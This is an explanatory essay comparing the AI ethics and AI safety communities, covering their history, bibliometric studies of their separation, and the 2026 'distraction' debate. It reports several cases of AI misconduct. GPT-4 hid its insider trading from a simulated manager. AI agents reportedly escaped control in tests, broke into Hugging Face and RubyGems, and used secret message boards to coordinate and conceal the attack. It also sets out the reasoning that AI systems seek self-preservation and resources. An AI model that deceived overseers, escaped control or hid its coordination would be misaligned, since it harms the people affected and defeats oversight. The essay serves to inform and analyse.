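# How Research Communities Split Over What the Real Problem Is: AI Ethics and AI Safety Compared with Environmentalism, Bioethics and Public Health

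## The split in AI research and what it is compared with

AI ethics and AI safety are two research communities that study how artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm. AI ethics focuses on harms from systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, bad labour conditions and a lack of accountability. AI safety aims to prevent severe harm from highly capable systems, including harm from people losing control of them. Members of both want AI to benefit society, but they have argued in public since at least 2016 over which problem is the real one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who moved into safety work in 2022, told an audience that year that the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Olle Häggström repeats the remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) and considers it exaggerated, though truer than one might wish. Environmentalism,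 bioethics and public health split in similar ways decades earlier, and there is a record of what happened to their rival communities.

### Two accounts of the real problem

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, along with machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. AI ethics researchers tend to treat a harmful AI system as a symptom of prejudice and inequality in society, which software reproduces and its wide use then amplifies. On this view, the people who build and sell the technology should answer for what it does.

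In a well-known example, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86% of another. They then assembled a new collection, balanced by gender and skin type, and ran the programs on it. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A company that looked only at average accuracy on the old photographs could easily have missed the gap.

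AI safety has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, but most of its current members came to it through other movements. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, names two: the "rationality" community, which formed largely online around the study of good reasoning, and effective altruism, whose followers try to work out where money and effort do the most good. For many people in these movements, the top priority is reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.

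Their argument, as Häggström sets it out, has two premises. The first is that people can fairly soon build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world. The second is that such a machine may pursue goals at odds with human welfare unless its developers take great care. This second premise depends on two further ideas. Almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine will not necessarily be kind. Almost any goal also gives a machine reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, since it can achieve little once someone switches it off. Making a system's goals match human ones is the "alignment" problem, and Häggström thinks nobody has a convincing plan for solving it.

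As an example of safety work, Häggström points to a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play a stock trader at a simulated firm and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip and hid the reason from its simulated manager. Häggström calls such cases relatively harmless, but he worries that a more capable model might deceive people broadly and in pursuit of a hidden goal.

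In both experiments, outsiders probed a company's finished product and found behaviour that its customers would not want. But Buolamwini and Gebru measured a fault in products already on sale, while Scheurer and colleagues found a warning sign whose importance depends on what one expects later systems to do. Bristow and colleagues trace the wider disagreement partly to these expectations. They say safety researchers generally think continued progress will produce agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider the probability of this negligible for the foreseeable future. Safety research also leans towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics research leans towards protecting those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues add that such neat descriptions are caricatures and that many individual researchers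 do not fit them.

### From *Superintelligence* to the letters of 2023

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the classic statement of the safety argument. Around 2015, researchers who shared his worry adopted the name "AI safety". David Krueger, a long-standing member of the community, sees the choice of name as a bid for legitimacy in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, because the name also covered respectable engineering questions such as how to keep self-driving cars from crashing.

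Over the same years other researchers found faults in software that companies and courts already used. Latanya Sweeney reported in 2013 that Google searches for first names common among black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record checks. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the risk scores that many American judges consult. It reported that the software wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones.

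A month later, in the New York Times opinion article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016), the researcher Kate Crawford wrote that warnings about machines smarter than humans had attracted millions of dollars, and called these warnings "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) made the case at more length in the journal *Nature*. They argued that hospitals and courtrooms were already using autonomous systems without an agreed method for assessing the lasting effects on the people subject to them. Both articles make what can be called the distraction claim, which is that concern about one problem reduces the attention, money or law that another receives.

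The two camps soon became hostile to each other. By early 2020, *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) described one camp that called the other's fears overblown, and members of the second who replied that their problem was far more important than any nearer-term one. Some of the scorn came from people who built AI, such as Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

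In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, announced that the company had forced her out after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports both sides. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant research, that its authors had allowed one day for internal review, and that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date and lost access to her email before she could. The draft covered the energy used in training, racist and abusive language in data sets too large for anyone to audit, research effort diverted from better approaches, and how easily fluent text misleads readers. More than 1,400 Google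 employees signed a protest. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", came out in March 2021.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months both communities were addressing the general public. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Its first footnote cites both *Superintelligence* and "Stochastic Parrots", but this did little to satisfy ethics researchers. The research institute Data & Society responded on 3 April with *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), which called for regulation of present harms and directed readers to a reply from DAIR, the institute Gebru had founded after leaving Google.

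A second statement followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had joined leading scientists in signing a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A few weeks later, VentureBeat reported, more than 250 members of the community around FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), the main academic conference on AI ethics, signed a statement of their own. They asked policymakers to act on years of existing research. The signatories included Gebru and Buolamwini, as well as Krueger and Andrew Critch, who both work on existential risk.

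The argument continued through the summer. Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the technical agenda of AI safety was inadequate, and said that large companies were reportedly investing in it while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current products. The linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", was blunter in the title of her August article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023).

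### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Many writers have called the two sides "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone found that these labels combine four different distinctions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects fall, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The same system can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, a scoring algorithm in use today might entrench inequality for generations, so neither label fits it. The labels also lead to confused arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. As two of Bostrom's defenders pointed out, Bostrom's argument never assumed that it would come soon.

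The labels have since become more misleading. In 2020, an ambitious forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away. Häggström writes that by 2024 such estimates were often under ten years, and he proposes dropping "long-term" altogether. Krueger thinks the word was wrong from the start because it implied that the danger was remote; he expects that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years. "Near-term" wrongly implies that discrimination will end soon, and Bristow and colleagues note that the word can make people who study discrimination sound short-sighted.

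"Ethics" and "safety" are also imperfect names because their meanings overlap. Protecting future generations is an ethical aim, and a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the person it flags. Language is part of the dispute, as Schneier on Security (2023) observed, and no neutral vocabulary exists. But neither name implies a forecast, and both communities accept them.

### Terms and tests

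A problem definition is a community's account of what is wrong, what causes it and who must act. A patron is a company, foundation or government that pays for a community's work or gives it official standing. Jurisdiction is recognised authority to answer a given kind of question, as doctors have over diagnosis. Whenever a government decides whom to consult about AI, its choice can affect who has jurisdiction. The remaining terms describe a division and its possible outcomes, and each needs a test that an outsider could apply to documents.

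| Term | Meaning | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Split | A lasting division, within a field that shares a broad aim, over which problem definition is right | People who profess the same aim publish rival accounts of the main problem, at dates at least five years apart |
| Cooperation | Joint work or joint demands in which each side commits something | Both names stand on one project or demand, and each side has put in money, staff or bargaining power |
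| Capture | A patron's interests change what a community studies, concludes or demands | Topics or findings that would hurt the patron disappear from the work it funds, while comparable researchers without its money keep them, or documents show the patron's hand |
| Irrelevance | Funders, governments and other researchers no longer use a community's problem definition | The definition drops out of grant programmes, laws and outside citations alike |
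| Lasting separation without conflict | Each community keeps its own questions and neither disputes the other's | For decades both have their own journals and funders, and neither makes the distraction claim against the other |

These outcomes can occur together. A patron might capture one community while the other slides into irrelevance.

In a July 2023 essay excerpted by OODA Loop, Bender objected to journalists who wrote of a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety, because the word implies a whole that later broke apart. The history supports her, since the two communities grew from different disciplines. As used here, however, "split" requires only a shared broad aim, and the articles of 2016 and the letters of 2023 meet that requirement.

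The other tests are stricter than they may seem. The press release for the extinction statement mentioned the need to address harms that people already feel, but this was polite mention and required nothing of its publisher. The safety researchers who signed the FAccT statement publicly backed the other community's demands, but nobody on the ethics side had to commit to anything in return. An October 2023 letter comes closer to cooperation. In it, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth-led campaign group, jointly asked for three American policies to deal with both present harms and emerging threats. But Encode Justice is an advocacy organisation and cannot stand in for AI ethics researchers.

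Establishing capture takes more evidence than Gebru's departure provides. Google was a patron, and the paper questioned a technology central to its business. But the paper still appeared, so the company did not change what the community concluded on that occasion. Bender feared "a chilling effect" on later work, and told MIT Technology Review that many leading ethics researchers were at large technology companies because the money was there. It would be capture if researchers at those companies then avoided the subject while their colleagues elsewhere did not.

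### Why these three fields

Bristow and colleagues treat climate change and the covid-19 pandemic as warnings of how division can damage a society's response. Those disputes divided whole electorates, and many of the people involved rejected the common aim outright. Environmentalism, bioethics and public health are closer comparisons because their members wanted broadly the same thing and disagreed about what stood in the way. Each field also has decades of budgets, laws and journals in which researchers can trace the outcome, whereas the public dispute in AI is about a decade old.

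Environmentalists agreed on protecting nature but disagreed over whether the main problem was wasted resources, vanishing wilderness or polluted neighbourhoods. Their larger organisations could draw on dues from mass memberships. The AI communities have no such income, so a single funder's change of mind can matter more in AI.

Bioethicists had to choose whether to focus on the survival of the human species or on the dilemmas of doctors and patients. They mostly judge treatments that other people develop. In AI, many ethics and safety researchers work for the companies whose systems they study, and some safety researchers help build those systems.

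Public health split over whether to improve living conditions or attack diseases one at a time. Both sides could count the sick and the dead, so opponents could check whether a new sewer or a vaccination campaign had worked. AI ethics has similar measurements, such as those in *Gender Shades*. The catastrophe that AI safety researchers want to prevent has not happened, so they have to argue from theory and from warning signs like the simulated stock trader.

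## How separate AI ethics and AI safety are

The letters and opinion articles of 2016 to 2023 show how prominent researchers argued in public, but they are weak evidence of how the thousands of other people in each community work. Since late 2025, three pairs of researchers have instead analyzed published papers to see how much each community publishes, who writes with whom, and how often authors discuss the other side. All three pairs used language models to help sort the papers, so the results depend heavily on the definitions they gave those models.

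### How much each community publishes

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven are general machine learning or language processing conferences, and three, including FAccT, specialise in ethics and society. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort each paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They then used the model again to remove papers that dealt with ethics or safety only in passing.

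Between 2020 and 2025, AI safety grew from almost nothing to about the size of AI ethics at these conferences. Safety papers rose from 34, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282, or 6.4%. Most of this growth came after 2023, when the share was still only 1.5%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but the conferences also grew, so the ethics share stayed between 5% and 7% and ended at 6.0%.

Safety researchers seldom publish at the ethics conferences, where only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared. Ethics researchers are more spread out, publishing about two-thirds of their papers at the general conferences. About 78% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. Studies of human participants appear in about 10% of ethics papers and about 1% of safety papers.

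Silva and Oduro are concerned about racism against Black people, which they argue safety researchers leave out of their idea of catastrophe. Eight safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities. This result is partly due to Silva and Oduro's sorting rules, which usually put work on social bias in language models in the ethics class. They acknowledge this, and they also checked each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms.

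The safety papers also focus less on catastrophe than the public argument suggests. Nearly three-quarters deal with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 deal mainly with biological weapons, deception, controlling untrustworthy models or testing for dangerous capabilities. The count probably understates how much of this work the community does, because it leaves out preprints and company reports, where laboratories publish much of it.

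The least reliable step was deciding whether ethics or safety was central to a paper. A second language model agreed with the first in 85% of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, was only 0.46. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most items belong in one category, as they did here. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 disagreements and judged the first model right in 29. The totals are therefore approximate, but such errors could hardly explain a thirteenfold rise.

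### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 examples, keyword matching alone wrongly included 41% of the papers that did not belong under safety and 56% of those that did not belong under ethics. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

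Roytburg and Miller still used keywords to assign each paper to a community. A paper with only safety terms counted as safety, one with only ethics terms counted as ethics, and any other paper counted as mixed. They labelled each author by pooling the results for all of that author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

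Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties join two authors from the same community. The network has 1,233 authors labelled safety and 1,003 labelled ethics, or 55.1% and 44.9% of the two groups combined. If these authors chose co-authors without regard to community, about 50.5% of ties (0.551² + 0.449²) would stay within one community. Nearly half would join authors from different communities, whereas Roytburg and Miller found that about one in six did.

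They also report that 73.5% of the ties involving at least one safety author join two safety authors. The equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. Both are lower than the overall 83.1% because each tie between the communities is counted in both figures. Random mixing would give about 38% for safety and 29% for ethics.

These numbers call for caution because the calculation above leaves out the largest group in the network, the mixed authors, who were 51% of those with two or more papers. The published percentages fit together only if there are two groups, so Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. Perhaps half of all active researchers do work on both kinds of problem, but the keyword lists may also have inflated the mixed group. They put "testing" and "validation" under safety and "transparency" under ethics, so a routine study of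 biased software could get its authors classed as mixed just by mentioning validation.

The way researchers are labelled also creates some of the separation. A joint paper's keywords count towards the label of everyone who wrote it, so when an ethics researcher and a safety researcher write together, at least one of them becomes a mixed author. The significance tests cannot correct for this, because they compare the real network with copies that have shuffled labels or rewired ties.

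Roytburg and Miller's abstract adds that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the table behind this claim counts authors rather than papers. It shows that 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety author and an ethics author pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most co-authorship networks, and the divide between ethics and safety adds very little to this concentration.

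By one of their measures, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Chains of five ties or fewer link 15.0% of pairs within ethics, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs and 23.6% of pairs within safety. The safety–ethics figure is still below the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

The 83.1% figure also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of the papers from Roytburg and Miller's study in their own collection and compared the two sets of labels. They agreed with 81.1% of the ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety ones, because Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes general work on making software robust and explainable. The "safety" side of the network is therefore mostly a broad group of engineers, many of whom may have no opinion about losing control of AI. The two communities probably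 keep to themselves, but the figure does not reliably measure how much.

### How authors treat the other side

Researchers who never write papers together might still read and criticise each other's work. To find out whether the two communities do, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each community, and had the language model GPT-6 Luna score them on two scales from 1 to 4. The figures here come from the October revision of their paper, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, first posted in March 2026.

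The engagement scale measures how directly authors address the other field's positions. A paper scores 1 if it never mentions the other field, even if it borrows that field's methods, and 2 if it cites the other field only in passing. It scores 3 if the other field's positions are a major thread and 4 if they are the central topic. The integration scale measures how far authors bring the concerns of both fields into one frame. A paper scores 1 if its authors work entirely within one field or treat the other only as an opponent, and 4 if they build a joint definition of the problem or a joint method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high on each scale, and combining the two scales gives four modes of engagement.

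| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online. Of the rest, 95.4% fall under disengagement. Coexistence papers present both fields' concerns without discussing the other field's arguments. Bridging papers discuss the arguments and try to combine them, while confrontation papers discuss and reject them.

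Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 it had first placed in one of the three rarer modes and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged ones. Initial agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations where the scores differed and changed their own scores if they found the explanations persuasive. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are not an independent check, because the raters had already read the model's explanations.

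The counts of 72, 59 and 32 are also rough because the sample of disengaged papers was small. If just one in every hundred papers the model classed as disengaged was actually engaged, the model missed about 34, which is more than the whole confrontation group. The finding that a large majority of papers are disengaged is much more reliable, since no plausible error rate would turn 95% into a minority.

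A low score does not show that researchers decided to avoid the other field, though the word "disengagement" suggests a decision. The safety papers came partly from a list of 35 laboratories and research groups, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, and they include a technical paper on generating images more quickly. There was no particular reason for it to discuss AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also do not compare their result with other neighbouring fields, so it is hard to tell whether 95% is unusual.

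About 40% of AI safety papers refer to AI ethics at least once, while only 25% of ethics papers refer to AI safety. Most of these references are superficial. When ethics researchers do discuss safety, they are much more likely to attack it than safety researchers are to attack ethics. Of the 32 papers that confront the other field, 26 come from ethics. Some argue, for example, that fears about losing control of AI assume systems that work far better than many of those in use. Safety researchers more often accept the other field alongside their own or try to connect the two. The counts do not explain this difference. Ethics researchers may be more hostile, or safety researchers may see little need to answer their critics while their field is growing so fast.

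### Neglect more than conflict

In published research, the two fields ignore each other far more often than they openly clash. For every paper that confronted the other field, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found about a hundred that ignored it and four that brought the two sets of concerns together. Most members of the two communities ask different questions and accept different kinds of evidence, so they can spend whole careers without having to disagree. Still, the split is not a case of lasting separation without conflict, because well-known ethics researchers do claim that AI safety is a distraction.

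In a 2024 summary of their argument, Bristow and colleagues describe the communities as overlapping. The subject matter partly supports this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging, list several problems that both fields study, such as how to explain a model's decisions and whether standard tests measure what they are meant to. But a shared problem does not by itself bring researchers together. None of the 91 bridging and confrontation papers dealt with making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

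Silva and Oduro found a clearer case of neglect. Several research teams have shown that filters for toxic language, and some methods of training models to behave well, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The teams framed and published their findings as ethics research, even though these are faults in safety measures that the people who build such measures would presumably want to know about.

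When authors engage with the other field, they often write about human values. Roughly a third of bridging papers and a third of confrontation papers deal with moral reasoning, and similar shares deal with teaching models what people want. About a tenth of disengaged papers deal with each topic. Bridging authors might take a safety technique and ask whose values it should instil, while confronting authors doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

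There is some evidence that the communities are drawing closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the language of the two sets of papers year by year and found that it was converging, mainly because safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose more uniform, may be part of the reason.

Papers are also where hostility is least likely to show, because reviewers and editors tend to discourage polemic. None of these collections includes social media or forums such as LessWrong, where many safety researchers talk to one another, and the open letters of 2023 would not appear in them either. Conflict may be much more common in those places than in conference papers, and politicians and funders are more likely to come across it there.

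## The case that the two concerns compete

In early September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX all called for AI development to slow down, saying that it might endanger humanity. Critics of the AI companies replied that such warnings distract from the people AI already harms. They made this claim repeatedly in the press that autumn, but it appears in few conference papers. There is also the reverse claim, that work on present harms takes up effort needed to address the larger danger.

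### How fear of extinction could crowd out other harms

The argument starts from scarce resources, since a legislature can pass only so many laws in a session and a foundation has a fixed budget. In 2023 Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers from mass surveillance, manipulation and military misuse of AI. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published the same year, described two ways this might happen. If governments see AI as an all-powerful machine, they compete to control it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Doomsday talk also lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

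Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever tech executives believe, their warnings of extinction give them a "highly convenient" excuse for ignoring damage that AI is known to do. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But the timing fits sincere alarm about as well as it fits convenience, because the warnings also came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, and in the same week that a departing Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said publicly that insiders feared human extinction.

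Timnit Gebru's version of the argument is about who writes the rules. On 29 September, the heads of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House. Two days later, in the Democracy Now! interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that executives were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how faulty the systems are. Warning that a product could overpower humanity also promotes it as powerful. She argues that companies use this reputation to lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" and so avoid liability under existing laws.

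Gebru calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Campaigners quoted in Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed* (2026) likewise objected to letting the companies regulate themselves. The voluntary standards fit Gebru's account, but a government reluctant to regulate might have preferred them even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Gebru's preferred remedy is to make the companies pay for the damage they cause. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, agrees that they should. But in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), he complains that some libertarians in the technology industry now use liability as an argument against any new regulation, and he thinks liability is useless without rules suited to AI.

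Meanwhile, people already harmed have to wait. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, says in remarks quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* that the most extreme existential arguments imply that a risk is not "big enough to care about" until it threatens the most privileged people. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, discussed Meta's agreement to pay at least $12 billion over accusations that it knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. Kak said that the harms had already caused suicides, and that fines after the event could not replace rules made in advance. Her example shows the harm that late regulation allows, but not that fear of extinction caused the delay.

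### Present harms are no longer what they were in 2016

When Kate Crawford called warnings about superhuman machines a distraction in 2016, the harms under discussion came mainly from software that sorts people, such as the programs that produce risk scores for judges. Gebru's best-known early work, the 2018 study of facial analysis, examined the same kind of fault. In an interview published by Fortune (2022), she also criticised large companies' AI priorities and AI-driven social media for serving Africa badly. The Noema and Nature articles added military AI to the list of harms a year later.

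By 2026 critics were giving more weight to the industry's physical growth and its military customers. Lennard's main examples are data centres and "AI war machines". In remarks to the BBC reported in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Emily Bender accused companies of "saying 'look over here'" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru repeated the older complaint that language models learn from an internet that "represents hegemonic views".

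This change makes the distraction claim more plausible in one respect. A company can correct a facial recognition program that fails on darker-skinned women and go on selling it. If a town refuses a data centre or an army gives up AI weapons, the company loses computing capacity or a customer. Companies therefore have more to gain from drawing attention away from present harms than they did in 2016. The new list also includes some very large harms. Nature's editorial observed that an arms race in military AI could itself end in catastrophic conflict, so the present harms that critics put first are not always the smaller danger.

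### The mirror claim

The opposite claim is that rules aimed at present harms use up political effort and leave the largest danger unaddressed. David Krueger, a safety researcher who dislikes the label "long-term", argues the second part forcefully. In Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), he called for regulation and moratoriums to stop AI systems from growing more powerful and complex, and said, "We just don't know how to build it safely." If he is right, a law against biased hiring software could work perfectly and still leave companies free to build a system nobody can control.

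The case for putting this danger first depends on its size and permanence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected loss at that probability is more than 800 million lives, far beyond any harm that AI does now. Extinction also could not be reversed, whereas a court can overturn an unjust decision and compensate the victim.

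The argument is even stronger if little time is left. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". On this view, a legislature that spends its next session on other AI problems might not get another chance to prevent that loss.

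This argument has two weak points. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and the conclusion changes greatly if the true chance is one in a million. And even if the danger is large, other work may not hinder efforts to prevent it. A hearing on biased software, for example, sets back AI safety only if legislators would otherwise have spent the time on loss of control.

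Safety researchers seldom say outright that the two concerns compete. Krueger himself signed the 2023 FAccT statement, and few of the confrontational papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found came from the safety side. The claim that stopping AI would solve both problems is easier to find. Ryan Calo, Crawford's co-author in 2016, later made a version of the distraction argument in the magazine Undark. One reader replied that by not developing AI "we could also mitigate or outright avoid" the other harms he had listed. This is too optimistic, since halting new models would not remove the risk scores already in courtrooms.

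### Three separate assertions

People who call extinction talk a distraction often assert three things together, and different evidence bears on each.

| Part | Assertion | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Concern about extinction reduces the attention, money or law given to present harms | Present harms keep or gain support while fear of extinction spreads |
| Motive | Companies promote the fear in order to gain from it | Companies that voice the fear accept avoidable costs, or voiced it before they could profit |
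| Fact | The feared capabilities are unreal | AI systems display those capabilities |

The causal part could be true even if the danger is real and every executive is sincere, because a report on extinction can still push a report on wrongful arrests off the front page. Surveys and budget records would be needed to show whether it usually does. The motive part could also be true on its own. A firm that sells flood insurance gains when people fear floods, but floods still happen, and the firm's advertising need not make anyone care less about fires. As for the fact part, CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and compares it to failed predictions of famine and overpopulation. Even if that is correct, the people who are afraid may be sincere and may take nothing away from other causes. The comparison is also weak support, because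 the failure of earlier predictions about food is little evidence of what software can do.

Commentators accept some parts and reject others. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction that humanity could be extinct by 2030 and says constant focus on such "fantasies" has made matters worse. But he defends Coxon, who made the prediction, against people who had called him a political operative without real evidence. Marcus thinks Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, though some of what he said was speculation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* objects to giving private companies such power over the future, whether or not AI will cause extinction.

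The evidence on motive is mixed. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, noted that executives who warned of disaster also wanted an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, and asked why they should have it "as a reward". Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had been stepping up the rhetoric in pursuit of stock market listings and defence contracts, and were now using it as an excuse not to list. Her explanation is hard to test if it fits both a company that sells shares and one that decides not to.

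Other evidence suggests that at least some of the fear is genuine. Gebru recalls asking Musk in 2015, years before ChatGPT existed, why he did not worry more about climate change. He answered that AI, unlike climate change, could kill every human. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, said in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that there are reasons to be cynical about the executives but that he believes they are sincere. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the September warnings, which a sales campaign should not cause. The distraction claim can also suit a company. Fortune (2023) reported that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, had called debates about human extinction a distraction.

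Even good evidence of a motive would not settle the factual part, although some writers treat the two as one question. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball presents extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. The industry's influence may explain why so many people have heard the story, but whether it is true depends on what the systems can do.

### What the agent break-ins of 2026 answer

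On 14 September, the day Lennard's article appeared, The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), a reply to people who dismiss the danger. Futrelle bases his argument on that summer's incidents. In late July OpenAI reported that AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own agents. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a widely used store of software code. The researchers who discovered that intrusion said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal login details, but OpenAI called the agents' actions benign.

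The Hugging Face case was much larger than it first seemed. In late August, independent researchers OpenAI had brought in published a 91-page report on it. About 1,200 agents had taken part. They had built secret message boards without permission and used them to plan the attack and try to cover it up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, wrote that it seemed to her more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". Futrelle concludes that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively.

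His evidence bears mainly on the factual part. It refutes the claim that AI agents cannot coordinate in large numbers, break into real systems or act against their developers' wishes, because they have now done all three. It does not show that they could overpower humanity. Futrelle grants that the agents displayed no superhuman intelligence, and Cotra's "halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement. Krueger said in August that people should expect such break-ins from systems that nobody understands well. One would expect roughly the same from the "faulty, unreliable systems" that Gebru describes, so both can cite the break-ins as support, although 1,200 agents working together are hard to describe as merely faulty.

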